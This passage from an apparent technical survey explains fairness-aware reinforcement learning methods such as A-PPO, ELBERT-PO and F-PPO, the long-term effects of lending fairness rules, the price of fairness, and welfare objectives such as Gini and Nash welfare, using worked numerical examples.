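Yu and colleagues leave the reward alone and change the advantage estimate that PPO uses to decide which actions to make more likely. Their method, A-PPO, replaces $\hat A_t$ with

$$\beta_0 \hat A_t + \beta_1 \min(0,\ \omega - \Delta_t) + \beta_2 \min(0,\ \Delta_t - \Delta_{t+1}),$$

and includes the last term only when $\Delta_t > \omega$. The $\beta_1$ term is a penalty for a gap that is too high, and the $\beta_2$ term is a penalty for a gap that is too high and still rising. With a tolerance of 0.05, an action that takes the gap from 0.20 to 0.23 gets penalties of $0.15\beta_1$ and $0.03\beta_2$. If the gap falls to 0.18 instead, only the $\beta_1$ penalty remains. The design comes from Lyapunov methods in control theory, which keep a system stable by making some measure of error shrink until it is small enough.

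The $\beta_1$ penalty probably does less than its description suggests. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO start from the formula

$$\nabla V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t\Bigr],$$

where $\nabla$ gives the direction in which to change the network's parameters. The gap $\Delta_t$ is already fixed when the policy acts at step $t$, so the penalty is the same number $b$ for every possible action. Its expected contribution is

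$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, b = b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The penalty can still affect training through PPO's clipping and through chance differences between batches, but on average it gives no direct push towards fairer actions. That push has to come from the $\beta_2$ penalty, which covers only the next step. A loan that widens the gap now and narrows it ten steps later receives a penalty for the first effect and no credit for the second. Xu and colleagues make the same criticism of this short horizon.

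A-PPO also has weights to choose. Yu and colleagues set $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to 0.05, 0.32 and 0.63 in the attention simulator, and to 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in the lending simulator.

They compared A-PPO with plain PPO, R-PPO, hand-designed rules and constrained policy optimization (CPO), a method that tries to keep an expected total cost within a limit. With six units of attention for five sites, A-PPO and R-PPO performed about equally well. With ten sites, the policy could no longer attend to every site, and A-PPO achieved a higher reward and a smaller gap than R-PPO. CPO was about as fair as A-PPO with ten sites but took two to three times as long to train as the PPO methods. Incident rates rose out of control under a hand-designed rule that sent each unit to the site most likely to have an incident.

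In lending, the fairest policy was hand-designed to equalise approval rates among qualified applicants, but it had access to the true repayment probabilities. A-PPO earned more without that information and was nearly as fair. In vaccination, A-PPO had no advantage over R-PPO. CPO was among the fairest methods in both simulators, but it made no profit in lending and had the lowest reward in vaccination.

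### Differentiating the gap itself

Xu and colleagues train on the gap in final totals directly. Let $S_g$ and $D_g$ be a group's expected total supply and demand over the episode, for example loans to qualified applicants and the number of qualified applicants. With two groups, their method, ELBERT-PO, maximises

$$J(\pi) = V^\pi - \alpha (Z_1 - Z_2)^2, \qquad Z_g = \frac{S_g}{D_g}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ controls the trade-off. This objective penalises the gap instead of strictly limiting it, so it doesn't guarantee that the final gap will be below a chosen number.

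The policy-gradient formula does not apply directly to a ratio of totals, but $S_g$ and $D_g$ are both ordinary sums. If the algorithm treats supply as if it were a reward, it can compute a supply advantage $A^S_{g,t}$, which measures how much more supply the group can expect after this decision than after the policy's average decision. It can compute a demand advantage $A^D_{g,t}$ in the same way. The quotient rule then gives

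$$\nabla Z_g = \frac{\nabla S_g}{D_g} - \frac{S_g \nabla D_g}{D_g^2} = \frac{\nabla S_g - Z_g \nabla D_g}{D_g}.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared gap is $2(Z_1 - Z_2)(\nabla Z_1 - \nabla Z_2)$. Writing every gradient in terms of its advantage and collecting the terms gives a single modified advantage:

$$A^{\text{fair}}_t = A_t - 2\alpha (Z_1 - Z_2)\left[\frac{A^S_{1,t} - Z_1 A^D_{1,t}}{D_1} - \frac{A^S_{2,t} - Z_2 A^D_{2,t}}{D_2}\right].$$

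PPO can use this number in place of the ordinary advantage with no other change to its update. In each round, the algorithm runs the policy for a batch of episodes, averages the totals to estimate $S_g$ and $D_g$, and uses two extra value networks per group to estimate the supply and demand advantages.

Suppose a lender approves 48 of 60 qualified applicants in group 1 and 15 of 30 in group 2, giving rates of 0.8 and 0.5. Compared with an average decision, a loan to someone in group 2 adds 1 to the group's expected supply. It also adds 0.4 to expected demand, because a borrower who repays is more likely to be qualified next time. The loan therefore raises group 2's rate by about $(1 - 0.5 \times 0.4)/30 \approx 0.027$. This increases the loan's advantage by $2\alpha \times 0.3 \times 0.027 \approx 0.016\alpha$, or 1.6 units of reward when $\alpha = 100$.

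Unlike A-PPO, this calculation includes effects at all later steps. But because equal ratios do not constrain demand, it also creates an unwelcome incentive. It penalises a decision that adds one qualified applicant in group 2 but no loans, because that decision lowers the group's rate.

### More than two groups

With several groups, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Only the groups at these two extremes affect the penalty's gradient, so the penalty does nothing to move the other groups' rates. Suppose five sites have discovery rates of 0.60, 0.59, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.40. Training lowers the first rate and raises the last. Once the first rate falls below 0.59, the second site becomes the highest and the direction of the update changes abruptly. Training can keep switching between sites like this.

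Xu and colleagues replace the maximum and minimum over $M$ groups with smooth versions:

$$b^{\text{soft}} = F_\beta(Z) + F_\beta(-Z), \qquad F_\beta(x) = \frac{\ln\bigl(e^{\beta x_1} + \dots + e^{\beta x_M}\bigr)}{\beta}.$$

The first term approximates the maximum and the second approximates minus the minimum. Every group now affects the gradient, and groups closer to an extreme affect it more. With $\beta = 20$, the three highest sites in the example receive about 40%, 32% and 26% of the downward pressure, so the update changes gradually when their order changes.

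The smoothed gap is never smaller than the true gap, and with $M$ groups it is at most $2\log M/\beta$ larger. For five groups, this bound is 3.2 at $\beta = 1$, 0.16 at $\beta = 20$ and 0.03 at $\beta = 100$. Discovery rates lie between 0 and 1, so a smoothed gap that could be off by 3.2 is a poor estimate of the true one. In the attention simulator, training with $\beta = 1$ left a relatively large gap. Training with $\beta = 20$ and $\beta = 100$ led to the same final gap, but with $\beta = 100$ the gap shrank slightly more slowly at first and the reward was less stable.

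### How the methods compare

Xu and colleagues first ran the vaccination and attention simulators as Yu and colleagues had used them. The methods' results hardly differed, and even plain PPO had a gap of only about 0.05 in the attention simulator, so Xu and colleagues made both simulators harder. In the new vaccination simulator, recovered people become susceptible again with a probability of 0.2 per step.

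The harder attention simulator has 30 units for five sites, a reward based only on missed incidents, and rates that rise much faster than they fall. The busiest site starts with a rate of 30, which rises by only 0.08 in a step without attention, while the quietest starts at 12.5 and rises by 2. Neglecting the busiest site therefore lowers the reward only slightly, so maximising reward alone can favour a policy that treats that site unfairly.

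| Simulator | Gap with ELBERT-PO | Gap with other methods | Reward with ELBERT-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.02 | 0.16 with plain PPO, more than 0.08 with R-PPO and A-PPO | High |
| Vaccination, harder version | 0.01 | 0.01 with R-PPO, relatively large with A-PPO | Equal to plain PPO, and above R-PPO and A-PPO |
| Attention, harder version | Lowest of the four | Higher with all three | Highest of the four |

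In the vaccination simulator, R-PPO matched ELBERT-PO's gap but got a much lower reward. A-PPO did poorly there, which fits the criticism that it looks only one step ahead.

It is clearer that ELBERT-PO has an advantage than how large that advantage is. The main comparison uses one set of penalty weights for each method in each simulator, and other weights might have improved the results for R-PPO or A-PPO. In lending, for example, Xu and colleagues set both of A-PPO's penalty weights to 0.25, half of what Yu and colleagues had used.

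### What the penalty weight does

Suppose each extra unit of gap $b$ brings the decision maker $c$ more reward, and the gap incurs a squared penalty with weight $\alpha$. The policy then maximises $cb - \alpha b^2$, which gives $b = c/(2\alpha)$. Doubling the weight therefore halves the gap, for example from 0.16 to 0.08 and then to 0.04. Each doubling reduces the gap by half as much as the one before, and the gap never reaches zero.

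Xu and colleagues found this pattern of diminishing returns in the harder attention simulator. But in some simulators, a very large weight made the gap grow again, perhaps because it made training unstable. Larger weights also usually made the reward grow more slowly during training. Suitable weights ranged from 10 in the original vaccination simulator to 200,000 in lending, so a designer cannot simply copy a weight from another problem.

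A larger weight lowered the final reward in both vaccination simulators, made no difference to it in the original attention simulator, and raised it in the lending simulator and, slightly, in the harder attention simulator. A fairness penalty cannot raise the best reward that any policy could achieve, so where the reward rose, training without the penalty must have missed the most rewarding policy.

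The lending results of Yu and colleagues suggest how this can happen. Plain PPO made fewer loans and less profit than A-PPO and R-PPO. The penalty may have pushed the policy towards approving more people, and many of those loans turned out to be profitable. The difference in reward between a fair policy and plain PPO is therefore not a reliable estimate of the reward lost by making a policy fair in these simulators.

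### How the learned policies closed the gap

Xu and colleagues tracked supply and demand during training to see what the policies had changed. In lending, ELBERT-PO approved more qualified people from the disadvantaged group, and approval rates among qualified applicants rose in both groups. But the number of qualified applicants in the disadvantaged group fell slightly, which helped close the gap without benefiting anyone. In vaccination, the policy hardly changed the number of infections in either community. It closed the gap mainly by giving more vaccines to the disadvantaged community and fewer to the other.

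In the attention simulator, much of the change came from how often incidents occurred at each site. They became less common at the site with the lowest discovery rate and more common at the site with the highest. The first change helps the worse-off site, but the second is a form of levelling down.

The separate term that Xu and colleagues suggest for keeping demand within bounds only adds a multiple of $A^D_{g,t}$ to the modified advantage, so it would be easy to include. They did not use it in their experiments because they saw no drastic fall in the disadvantaged group's demand. Another option is to set the long-term requirement on people's states instead of on a ratio, as Hu and colleagues do in F-PPO.

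## What fairness at each step does to groups over time

A lender can approve two groups at equal rates every month while the gap between their credit scores widens. Whether equal treatment narrows the gap depends on how approvals and refusals affect applicants and whether the lender plans for those effects.

### Too many loans in a single round

Liu and colleagues traced the effect through one round of lending. In their simulation, a repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score, a default removes 150, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The lender approves applicants from the highest score down, so the first loans in a group raise its mean score, later loans raise it less, and eventually further loans lower it. Liu and colleagues call the graph of the change in mean score against the approval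 rate the *outcome curve*.

In an invented group A, 20% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 30% have a 70% chance and 50% have a 40% chance. On average, a loan raises the first subgroup's scores by 52.5 points and the second's by 7.5, and lowers the third's by 60.

| Approval rate in group A | Change in the group's mean score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.75 |
| 71.25% | 0 |
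| 80% | −5.25 |

If a default costs the lender four times what a repayment earns, the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. With no fairness rule, it approves only the safest 20% of group A. Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising lender never lowers a group's mean score if every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score. They consider this condition realistic because a lender loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when a borrower repays.

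Suppose 80% of applicants in group B have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance. With no fairness rule, the lender approves 80% of this group. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups, and the most profitable rate depends on the groups' sizes. If group A is small, the lender would rather make some bad loans there than give up many good ones in group B.

| Group A's share of applicants | Group A under demographic parity | Group A under equal opportunity |
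|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% approval, −5.25 points | 85% approval, −8.4 points |
| 18% | 80% approval, −5.25 points | 50% approval, +12.75 points |
| 30% | 50% approval, +12.75 points | 50% approval, +12.75 points |

Either rule can therefore help or harm the disadvantaged group, and Liu and colleagues found no general answer to which is better for it. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to that group. If the group has a few excellent borrowers and many poor ones, the lender may already approve a larger share of its qualified members than of the other group's. Equalising those shares then means approving fewer people in the disadvantaged group.

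The simulation used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers as an 18% minority. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's mean score, while equal opportunity changed it about as much as no rule did. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither rule lowered the score, because the lender was so cautious that even the approval rate demographic parity set for both groups stayed low.

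A penalty on the gap can also cause too much lending if its weight is large. Liu and colleagues show that as the weight grows, the lender's policy moves from the profit-maximising one to the one that satisfies the rule exactly. Fairness rules do better if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because it then lends too little to begin with and extra loans have more room to help.

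If the lender can predict how loans affect scores, it could instead maximise the disadvantaged group's mean score while capping its own lost profit. In the example, it would approve 50% of group A. For every 100 applicants in the group, this would cost the lender the profit from 15 repaid loans.

### How people respond over many rounds

One round cannot show where a population ends up. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* follows the share of qualified people in each group when a lender repeatedly picks the policy with the best immediate reward, with or without a fairness rule. If $\alpha_t$ is a group's qualified share at step $t$, then

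$$\alpha_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,g^0_t + \alpha_t\,g^1_t,$$

where $g^0_t$ is the chance that an unqualified member becomes qualified and $g^1_t$ is the chance that a qualified member stays qualified. Both chances depend on the lender's decisions. Approval may give people resources or encouragement that help them qualify next time, which the paper calls the "leg-up" effect. It may also reduce their motivation to make an effort.

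An example with fixed approval rates shows why this matters. Suppose first that approval raises people's chance of being qualified in the next round. In group 1 the chance is 80% after an approval and 50% after a refusal, and in group 2 it is 60% and 30%. Suppose instead that approval lowers the chance, so that it is 50% after an approval and 80% after a refusal in group 1, and 30% and 60% in group 2. The table shows the long-run qualified share of each group.

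| Effect of approval | No rule, with approval rates of 70% and 30% | Demographic parity, with a rate of 50% in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people qualify | 71% and 39% | 65% and 45% |
| Reduces motivation | 59% and 51% | 65% and 45% |

Parity narrows the gap from 32 points to 20 if approval helps, and widens it from 8 points to 20 if approval reduces motivation. The paper proves the same pattern for demographic parity and equal opportunity when the groups respond differently to decisions but equally qualified people have the same distribution of scores in each group. The proof assumes that the population can settle at only one pair of qualified shares. The disadvantaged group does not overtake the other in either case.

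The results change if the groups respond alike but the scores are biased. Suppose approval helps people qualify, and unqualified members of one group tend to have lower scores than unqualified members of the other. When a good loan earns enough relative to the loss on a bad one, equal opportunity narrows the gap in qualification rates. Demographic parity may narrow the gap or reverse it, leaving the other group disadvantaged. If the groups would become equally qualified without a fairness rule, imposing either one makes them unequal whenever their score distributions differ.

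Liu and colleagues model lending as a mixed case, because approval helps people who repay and harms those who default. The paper warns that in mixed cases, small changes in the scores or the responses can reverse the conclusion.

A lender that must be fair at every step can still improve long-run results by giving up some immediate reward. If approval helps people become or stay qualified, lower cut-offs raise the qualified share in both groups. If approval reduces their motivation, higher cut-offs do. Using a separate cut-off for each group can equalise their qualified shares, but only if both groups can reach the same share. In the example where approval helps, group 1 can reach any share from 50% to 80% and group 2 any share from 30% to 60%, so both can reach 55%. If group 2 could reach at most 40%, no lending policy would make them equal, and support such as training would have to change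 how people respond to lending decisions. Raising either the chance of becoming qualified or the chance of staying qualified always raises the long-run qualified share.

In simulations based on credit scores where approval helped people qualify, demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did, and in some settings equal opportunity widened the gap. In simulations of detention decisions with no fairness rule, reoffending rates kept oscillating in 29% of the tested settings where detention made reoffending less likely. The researchers chose how people would respond to decisions in all these simulations, so the results do not show which effect is stronger in a real population.

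### Giving up a short-term gain

A lender usually does not know how people will respond. Yin, Raab and colleagues, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023), therefore let a program learn the responses while it makes decisions. The state is the whole population's distribution of features, qualifications and groups. The action is a choice of decision rule, such as a score cut-off for each group. The program minimises total loss over $H$ steps, subject to a limit on total disparity over those steps. The disparity can be a gap in approval rates or in people's qualifications. A program that considers only the current step cannot reduce the gap in qualifications, because decisions affect qualifications only at later steps.

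Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, adds a bonus for actions whose effects it knows little about and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier after every episode. Over $K$ episodes, its total regret and its total excess disparity are both at most of order

$$H^2\sqrt{d^3K},$$

leaving out logarithms, with high probability. Here $d$ is the number of features that describe a combination of state and action. The guarantee says little about early episodes. With 100 steps, ten features and a constant factor of 1, the bound is about $316{,}000\sqrt K$. The total loss cannot exceed $100K$ anyway, so the bound is informative only after about 10 million episodes. It also applies to a signed total, so violations can cancel.

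The proof assumes that the rewards, the disparity and the chances of moving between states are all linear in the $d$ features. It also requires a policy that is strictly within the limit. Yin and colleagues estimated suitable features with a neural network before running the algorithm, and these only approximately satisfied the linearity assumption. They also tested R-TD3, a deep reinforcement learning method without a guarantee, which minimises

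$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[\left(1-\frac{t}{H}\right)\text{loss}_t + \frac{t}{H}\,\text{disparity}_t\right].$$

In a 150-step episode, disparity has a weight of 10% at step 15 and 90% at step 135. Unlike a strict rule applied at every step, the program can therefore allow early gaps to reach a fairer state later.

One experiment used a simulated population based on the Adult dataset of US incomes. The learners had to maximise correct approvals while limiting the gap in approval rates between groups. Short-sighted policies, including those with a fairness penalty, led to unequal qualification rates and earned less reward in the long run. The penalised policy that maximised average reward increasingly violated demographic parity. Both reinforcement learning methods raised qualification rates to high levels in both groups.

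In a synthetic population, high approval rates lowered people's later qualification. L-UCBFair gave up some correct approvals early on, and the population became more qualified. The short-sighted policy, which pursued immediate reward, ended up with a higher total loss. The experiment's reward did not penalize approving unqualified people, so it strongly favored approving almost everyone in the short term, which lowered later qualification. A lender that loses money on defaults would have less reason to make this mistake.

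Looking ahead did not remove every trade-off. In another test on the income-based population, R-TD3 reduced total disparity faster than the same method without a fairness term, but its total loss was higher. Yin and colleagues add that people may find early unfairness hard to accept, especially when the promised benefits depend on assumptions that may not hold. They also say that validating such a method would require using it on a real population, which raises ethical problems.

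### Fair decisions now and similar scores later

F-PPO, from Hu and colleagues, pursues both aims during training. It handles decisions directly, by changing some of them before the program learns from them. After the policy picks an action, the algorithm checks whether another action would make the gap between groups smaller over a recent window, which covers 300 steps in the lending simulator. It switches to that action if the policy gives the two actions similar probabilities:

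$$|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a' \mid s)| < \tau.$$

With $\tau = 0.2$, for example, the algorithm can reverse a loan decision only if the policy's approval probability is between 40% and 60%. This limit is meant to protect profit by allowing changes only to uncertain decisions. In the lending experiment, though, $\tau$ started at zero and rose during training. By the formula Hu and colleagues give, it reaches about 0.99 after 350 rounds. The algorithm can then reverse any decision to which the policy gives a probability below about 99.7%.

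For the long term, F-PPO adjusts the advantage in proportion to the change in the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two groups' score distributions, which measures how far apart they are. The adjustment also depends on whether the current gap in decisions is within a tolerance, which Hu and colleagues set to 0.05 in lending.

| Current gap in decisions | Score distributions move closer | Score distributions move apart |
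|---|---|---|
| Within the tolerance | Bonus | No change |
| Above the tolerance | No change | Penalty |

When the two aims conflict, the algorithm does not adjust the advantage. The adjustment uses only the change from one step to the next, so F-PPO has the same short horizon as A-PPO.

In the lending simulator, F-PPO, A-PPO and a hand-designed equal-opportunity policy all kept the gap in approval rates among qualified applicants below 0.1, and all the methods earned similar rewards. But the distance between the groups' scores kept falling under F-PPO and rose under A-PPO, which did worst of all the methods on this measure. So a policy can approve qualified applicants at similar rates across groups while the groups' scores grow further apart. In the attention simulator, A-PPO spread attention most evenly but did poorly on both reward and the long-term measure. F-PPO did best on the long-term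 measure and still earned a high reward.

Hu and colleagues also trained a version that kept the long-term adjustment but never changed actions. It did not reliably keep decisions fair during training, so changing actions matters. They report no version that changed actions without the long-term adjustment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in scores comes from the adjustment.

### Where the gap in gains comes from

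Two groups may end up further apart under a policy because it gives one group more useful approvals, because earlier decisions put people in better or worse positions, or because other conditions would have separated the groups anyway. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* separates these causes by comparing three totals for each group. The first two are the group's expected gain in qualification under the actual policy and its expected gain if the lender refuses everyone. The third is a hypothetical total in which people move from state to state as they do under the actual policy, but each step counts only the gain they would have made after a refusal.

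With invented numbers, the calculation works as follows.

| Expected gain in points | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Actual movements, gains as if refused | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone refused | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The *direct effect* is the part of the gap that comes from the immediate gains after approvals, here $6-3=3$. The *indirect effect* comes from the states the policy has moved people into, and equals $3-1=2$. The remaining 1 point of the gap is the *spurious effect*, which would exist even if the lender approved nobody. A lender can shrink the direct effect by changing whom it approves, but it can only offset the spurious effect, because no lending decision changes it.

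The paper uses this split to compare equal gains with *benefit fairness*, which requires equal approval chances for people in different groups who would gain equally from approval. The two aims agree if applicants in both groups have the same mix of potential gains, because benefit fairness then makes the direct effect zero. They conflict if the mixes differ. Suppose a loan would add 10 points for 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, and nothing for anyone else. Approving everyone who would gain satisfies benefit fairness, but it adds an average of 8 points in group 1 and 4 in group 2. To equalise these averages, the lender would have to refuse some people in group 1 while approving people in group 2 who would gain no more from a loan.

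Two variants of PPO implement these aims. PPO-C subtracts a penalty for the squared gap in total gains, and PPO-Cb adds a penalty for violations of benefit fairness. In three versions of the lending simulator, both had smaller gaps in gains than plain PPO, A-PPO and the version of F-PPO that doesn't change actions. PPO-C earned about as much as these alternatives, while PPO-Cb tended to earn less. During training, the direct effect changed more than the indirect effect, so the methods mostly corrected immediate differences. A heavier penalty for violating benefit fairness reduced the direct effect further.

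Equal gains preserve any starting difference between two groups. If one group has a mean score of 600 and the other 500, and both gain 50 points, the gap is still 100. The paper therefore adds the starting difference to the gap that the policy has to close. With this change, PPO-C and PPO-Cb also brought the groups' score distributions closer together than the alternatives did. This is stronger evidence than the smaller gap in gains, because these methods are trained to reduce that gap.

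### The price of fairness in one round

The methods above show that planning can reduce gaps between groups, but not how much a lender must give up to do so. Jabbari and Wang study this question when the gap between the groups' mean scores after lending is limited. For a single round of lending, they prove that the price of fairness can approach 1, using groups that differ in only a few members.

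Suppose 99% of each group have almost no chance of repaying, so lending to them would lose the lender money and lower their scores. The other 1% of group A are certain to repay. The other 1% of group B have scores one point lower and only about a 50.5% chance of repaying, so the lender just breaks even on them. A repayment adds 10 points to a borrower's score and a default removes 10. Lending to the 1% in each group therefore raises group A's mean score by 0.1 points but group B's by only about 0.001. Group A's mean starts 0.01 points higher. If the final gap between the means can be at most 0.02 points, the lender can serve only about 11% of the reliable borrowers in group A, and the price of fairness is 89%. If the limit is 0.01 points, the price of fairness is 99%.

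The example depends on a limit that is strict relative to the small number of people who can receive loans. At a limit of 0.2 points, the lender could serve every profitable borrower and the price would be zero. The example also needs a sharp rise in the chance of repayment between two neighbouring scores. The proof for nearly identical groups covers only lenders that never make a loan that both loses money and lowers the borrower's expected score. The price can be much lower if the disadvantaged group has enough profitable borrowers that lending to them closes most of the gap.

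### Investing over many rounds

Over many rounds, a lender can invest in everyone whose expected score would rise, even if the first loans lose money. As scores rise to the maximum, more borrowers become profitable. The early losses matter less the longer the process runs. Suppose the lender loses 5 units per person per round for 20 rounds, then earns 30 per person per round, the most any policy can earn. The price of fairness is at most 23% over 100 rounds and 2.3% over 1,000.

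Individual defaults complicate this argument, because a person whose score is expected to rise may default, and their score may then fall so far that the lender stops lending to them. Jabbari and Wang deal with this in two ways, both requiring strong assumptions.

In one version, scores change after every loan, and the lender keeps lending only to people who have never defaulted. The chance that an eligible person defaults must be at most

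$$\frac{\beta}{N x_{\max}},$$

where $\beta$ is a lower bound on group A's advantage from eligible people's scores, $x_{\max}$ is the maximum score, and $N$ is a large constant. With $\beta = 10$, $x_{\max}=100$ and $N=10$, the limit is 1%. Each repayment must also cut the chance of default to a third or less, for example from 1% to 0.33% and then 0.11%, and people with the maximum score must never default. With a probability of at least 99%, the gap between the groups then shrinks by more than $\beta/2$. The price of fairness approaches a small number proportional to the highest chance of default.

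Under these assumptions, lending would rarely require the investment that motivates the policy. If every eligible borrower repays at least 99% of the time, lending to them loses money on average only if a default costs more than 99 times the profit on a repaid loan. The policy also permanently excludes anyone who defaults once.

In the other version, the lender makes many loans to each person before updating the score. The average result is then close to the expected one, so defaults need not be as rare. The lender must make at least $5(C^+-C^-)\ln T$ loans to each person per round, where $C^+$ is the gain after a repayment, $C^-$ is the (negative) change after a default and $T$ is the number of rounds. Over 100 rounds, if a repayment adds 2 points and a default removes 2, this is about 92 loans per person in every round. The expected change in score must also be a positive whole number at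 every score. Under these conditions, with at least 99% probability, the gap becomes as small as the designers choose and the price of fairness falls to zero in the long run.

Both results assume a fairness limit loose enough to allow the gap caused by people the lender never serves. The theory therefore does not show how to help those with the poorest prospects.

### One million simulated borrowers

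Jabbari and Wang tested the idea on 1,000,000 simulated people over 100 steps and averaged five runs. Group A made up 70% of the population and had a mean score of 90 out of 100, while Group B had a mean of 70. The chance of success rose linearly with the score, which breaks the assumption that each success cuts the chance of failure to a third.

| Policy | What it does at each step |
|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Maximises immediate profit |
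| Investment | Maximises the expected growth in scores |
| Limited gap | Maximises profit while keeping the expected gap in mean scores within 0.01 |
| Zero gap | Maximises profit while making the expected mean scores equal |

The investment policy reduced the gap between the groups and earned more in total than any of the other three policies. Although it had no fairness rule, it did better than a policy that required equal expected means at every step. A smaller test with 10,000 people over 50 steps showed the same pattern in the gap, with more variation between runs. These results suggest that the investment policy can work under weaker conditions than the proofs require.

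Jabbari and Wang say that every profitable loan in their experiments also raises the borrower's expected score, but their published baseline values contradict this. They list a profit of 2 and a loss of 2 for the lender, and a gain of 2 points and a loss of 14 for the borrower. With those values, a loan to someone with a 70% chance of success earns the lender an average of 0.8 units and lowers the borrower's score by an average of 2.8 points. The investment policy would then refuse almost everyone in group B. The two losses may have been swapped in the text. If the lender loses 14 units on a failed loan and the borrower loses 2 points, the lender loses an average of 2.8 units on the same loan and the borrower's score rises by an average of 0.8 points, which fits both the stated condition and the reported success of the policy.

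The simulation also doesn't limit the number of loans. When money is short, a lender has to choose whom to help first, and the choice with the largest immediate benefit may not be the best one over time. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025), cited by Jabbari and Wang, identifies conditions under which helping the worst-off first leads to better long-run results than maximising total welfare at each step.

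This can happen when neglect does lasting damage. Suppose an agency can help one of two households each month. One has an income of 10, which aid raises by 3, and the other has an income of 4, which aid raises by 2. If the poorer household gets no aid in the first month, it loses its entire income in the second. If the agency helps the richer household both times, the households' combined income is 17 in the first month and 16 in the second. If it helps the poorer household first and the richer one second, their combined income is 16 and then 19. The first plan produces more income in the first month, but the second produces more over both months, 35 compared with 33.

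## Choosing a welfare objective for several stakeholders

The agency in the last example judged its plans by the two households' combined income, but other welfare objectives can lead to very different policies. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) warns that choosing among objectives is not straightforward, because each defines a good result differently.

### Four objectives

Suppose a reservoir supplies two farms and a fishery, and its operator has three policies for releasing water over a season. Each stakeholder's return is its production in tonnes, with the fishery last:

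$$P=(9,9,1), \qquad Q=(5,5,4), \qquad R=(4.5,4.5,4.5).$$

For now, the operator must choose one of these policies and cannot randomize among them. Let $V_i$ be the return of stakeholder $i$, and let $V_{(1)} \le \dots \le V_{(n)}$ be the sorted returns.

- The *sum of returns* is $\sum_i V_i$.
- *Minimum welfare* is $\min_i V_i$. A policy that maximises it is a *max-min policy*.
- *Generalized Gini welfare* is $\sum_j w_j V_{(j)}$, with weights $w_1 \ge \dots \ge w_n \ge 0$ that add up to 1. Economists devised it to measure income inequality, as *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.
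- *Nash welfare* is the product $\prod_i V_i$. Its logarithm, $\sum_i \log V_i$, ranks policies in the same order.

| Objective | P | Q | R | Best policy | Best policy with fish in units of 100 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 19 | 14 | 13.5 | P | R |
| Minimum welfare | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | R | P |
| Gini, weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | P | R |
| Gini, weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 | R | P |
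| Nash welfare | 81 | 100 | 91.1 | Q | Q |

In the last column, the operator records the fishery's catch in units of 100 kg instead of tonnes, so its returns become 10, 40 and 45. The sums are then 28, 50 and 54, and the minimums are 9, 5 and 4.5. The actual amounts of water and fish are unchanged, but the best policy changes under every objective except Nash welfare.

Generalized Gini welfare equals minimum welfare when all the weight is on the lowest return, and it ranks policies as the sum does when the weights are equal. In the original units, P is best if the weight on the lowest return is below 0.5625, and R is best if it is higher. No choice of weights makes Q best.

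### Efficiency, impartiality and transfers

Weng (2019), in another paper titled *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out three properties that a fair welfare objective should have.

*Efficiency* means that the score rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. Minimum welfare is not efficient, since it stays at 4 when the returns change from (4, 4, 4) to (4, 4, 7). A refinement called *leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest returns, then the third-lowest, and so on. But leximin ranks (1, 1, …, 1) above (0, 100, …, 100), which Weng considers debatable. Generalized Gini welfare is efficient if all its weights are positive.

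*Impartiality* means that only the returns matter, not who receives them, so (9, 9, 1) and (1, 9, 9) get the same score. All four objectives are impartial. Weng assumes that the stakeholders do not differ in any relevant way. If the fishery supported ten families and each farm supported one, treating the three businesses impartially would not treat the families impartially.

Under the *Pigou–Dalton transfer principle*, moving some return from a better-off stakeholder to a worse-off one should raise the score, as long as the two do not change places. For example, moving 2 tonnes turns (9, 9, 1) into (9, 7, 3). Nash welfare rises from 81 to 189, and Gini welfare with the first set of weights rises from 5 to 5.33. The sum stays at 19, as it would after any such transfer. Minimum welfare rises here, but it stays the same when a transfer does not involve the worst-off stakeholder, such as a change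 from (9, 5, 1) to (8, 6, 1). Generalized Gini welfare satisfies the principle if each weight is strictly smaller than the one before.

### Two families that are really one

*Power means* connect the sum, Nash welfare and minimum welfare:

$$M_p(V) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$ the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks policies the same way as the sum. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them the same way as Nash welfare, and as $p$ approaches $-\infty$ it becomes the minimum. Lower values of $p$ give more importance to low returns. For the reservoir, P is best when $p$ is above about 0.14, R is best when $p$ is below about −5.2, and Q is best in between. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) notes that power means satisfy the transfer principle whenever $p<1$.

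*Alpha-fairness* writes the same family as a sum:

$$W_\alpha(V) = \sum_i \frac{V_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \ne 1), \qquad W_1(V) = \sum_i \log V_i.$$

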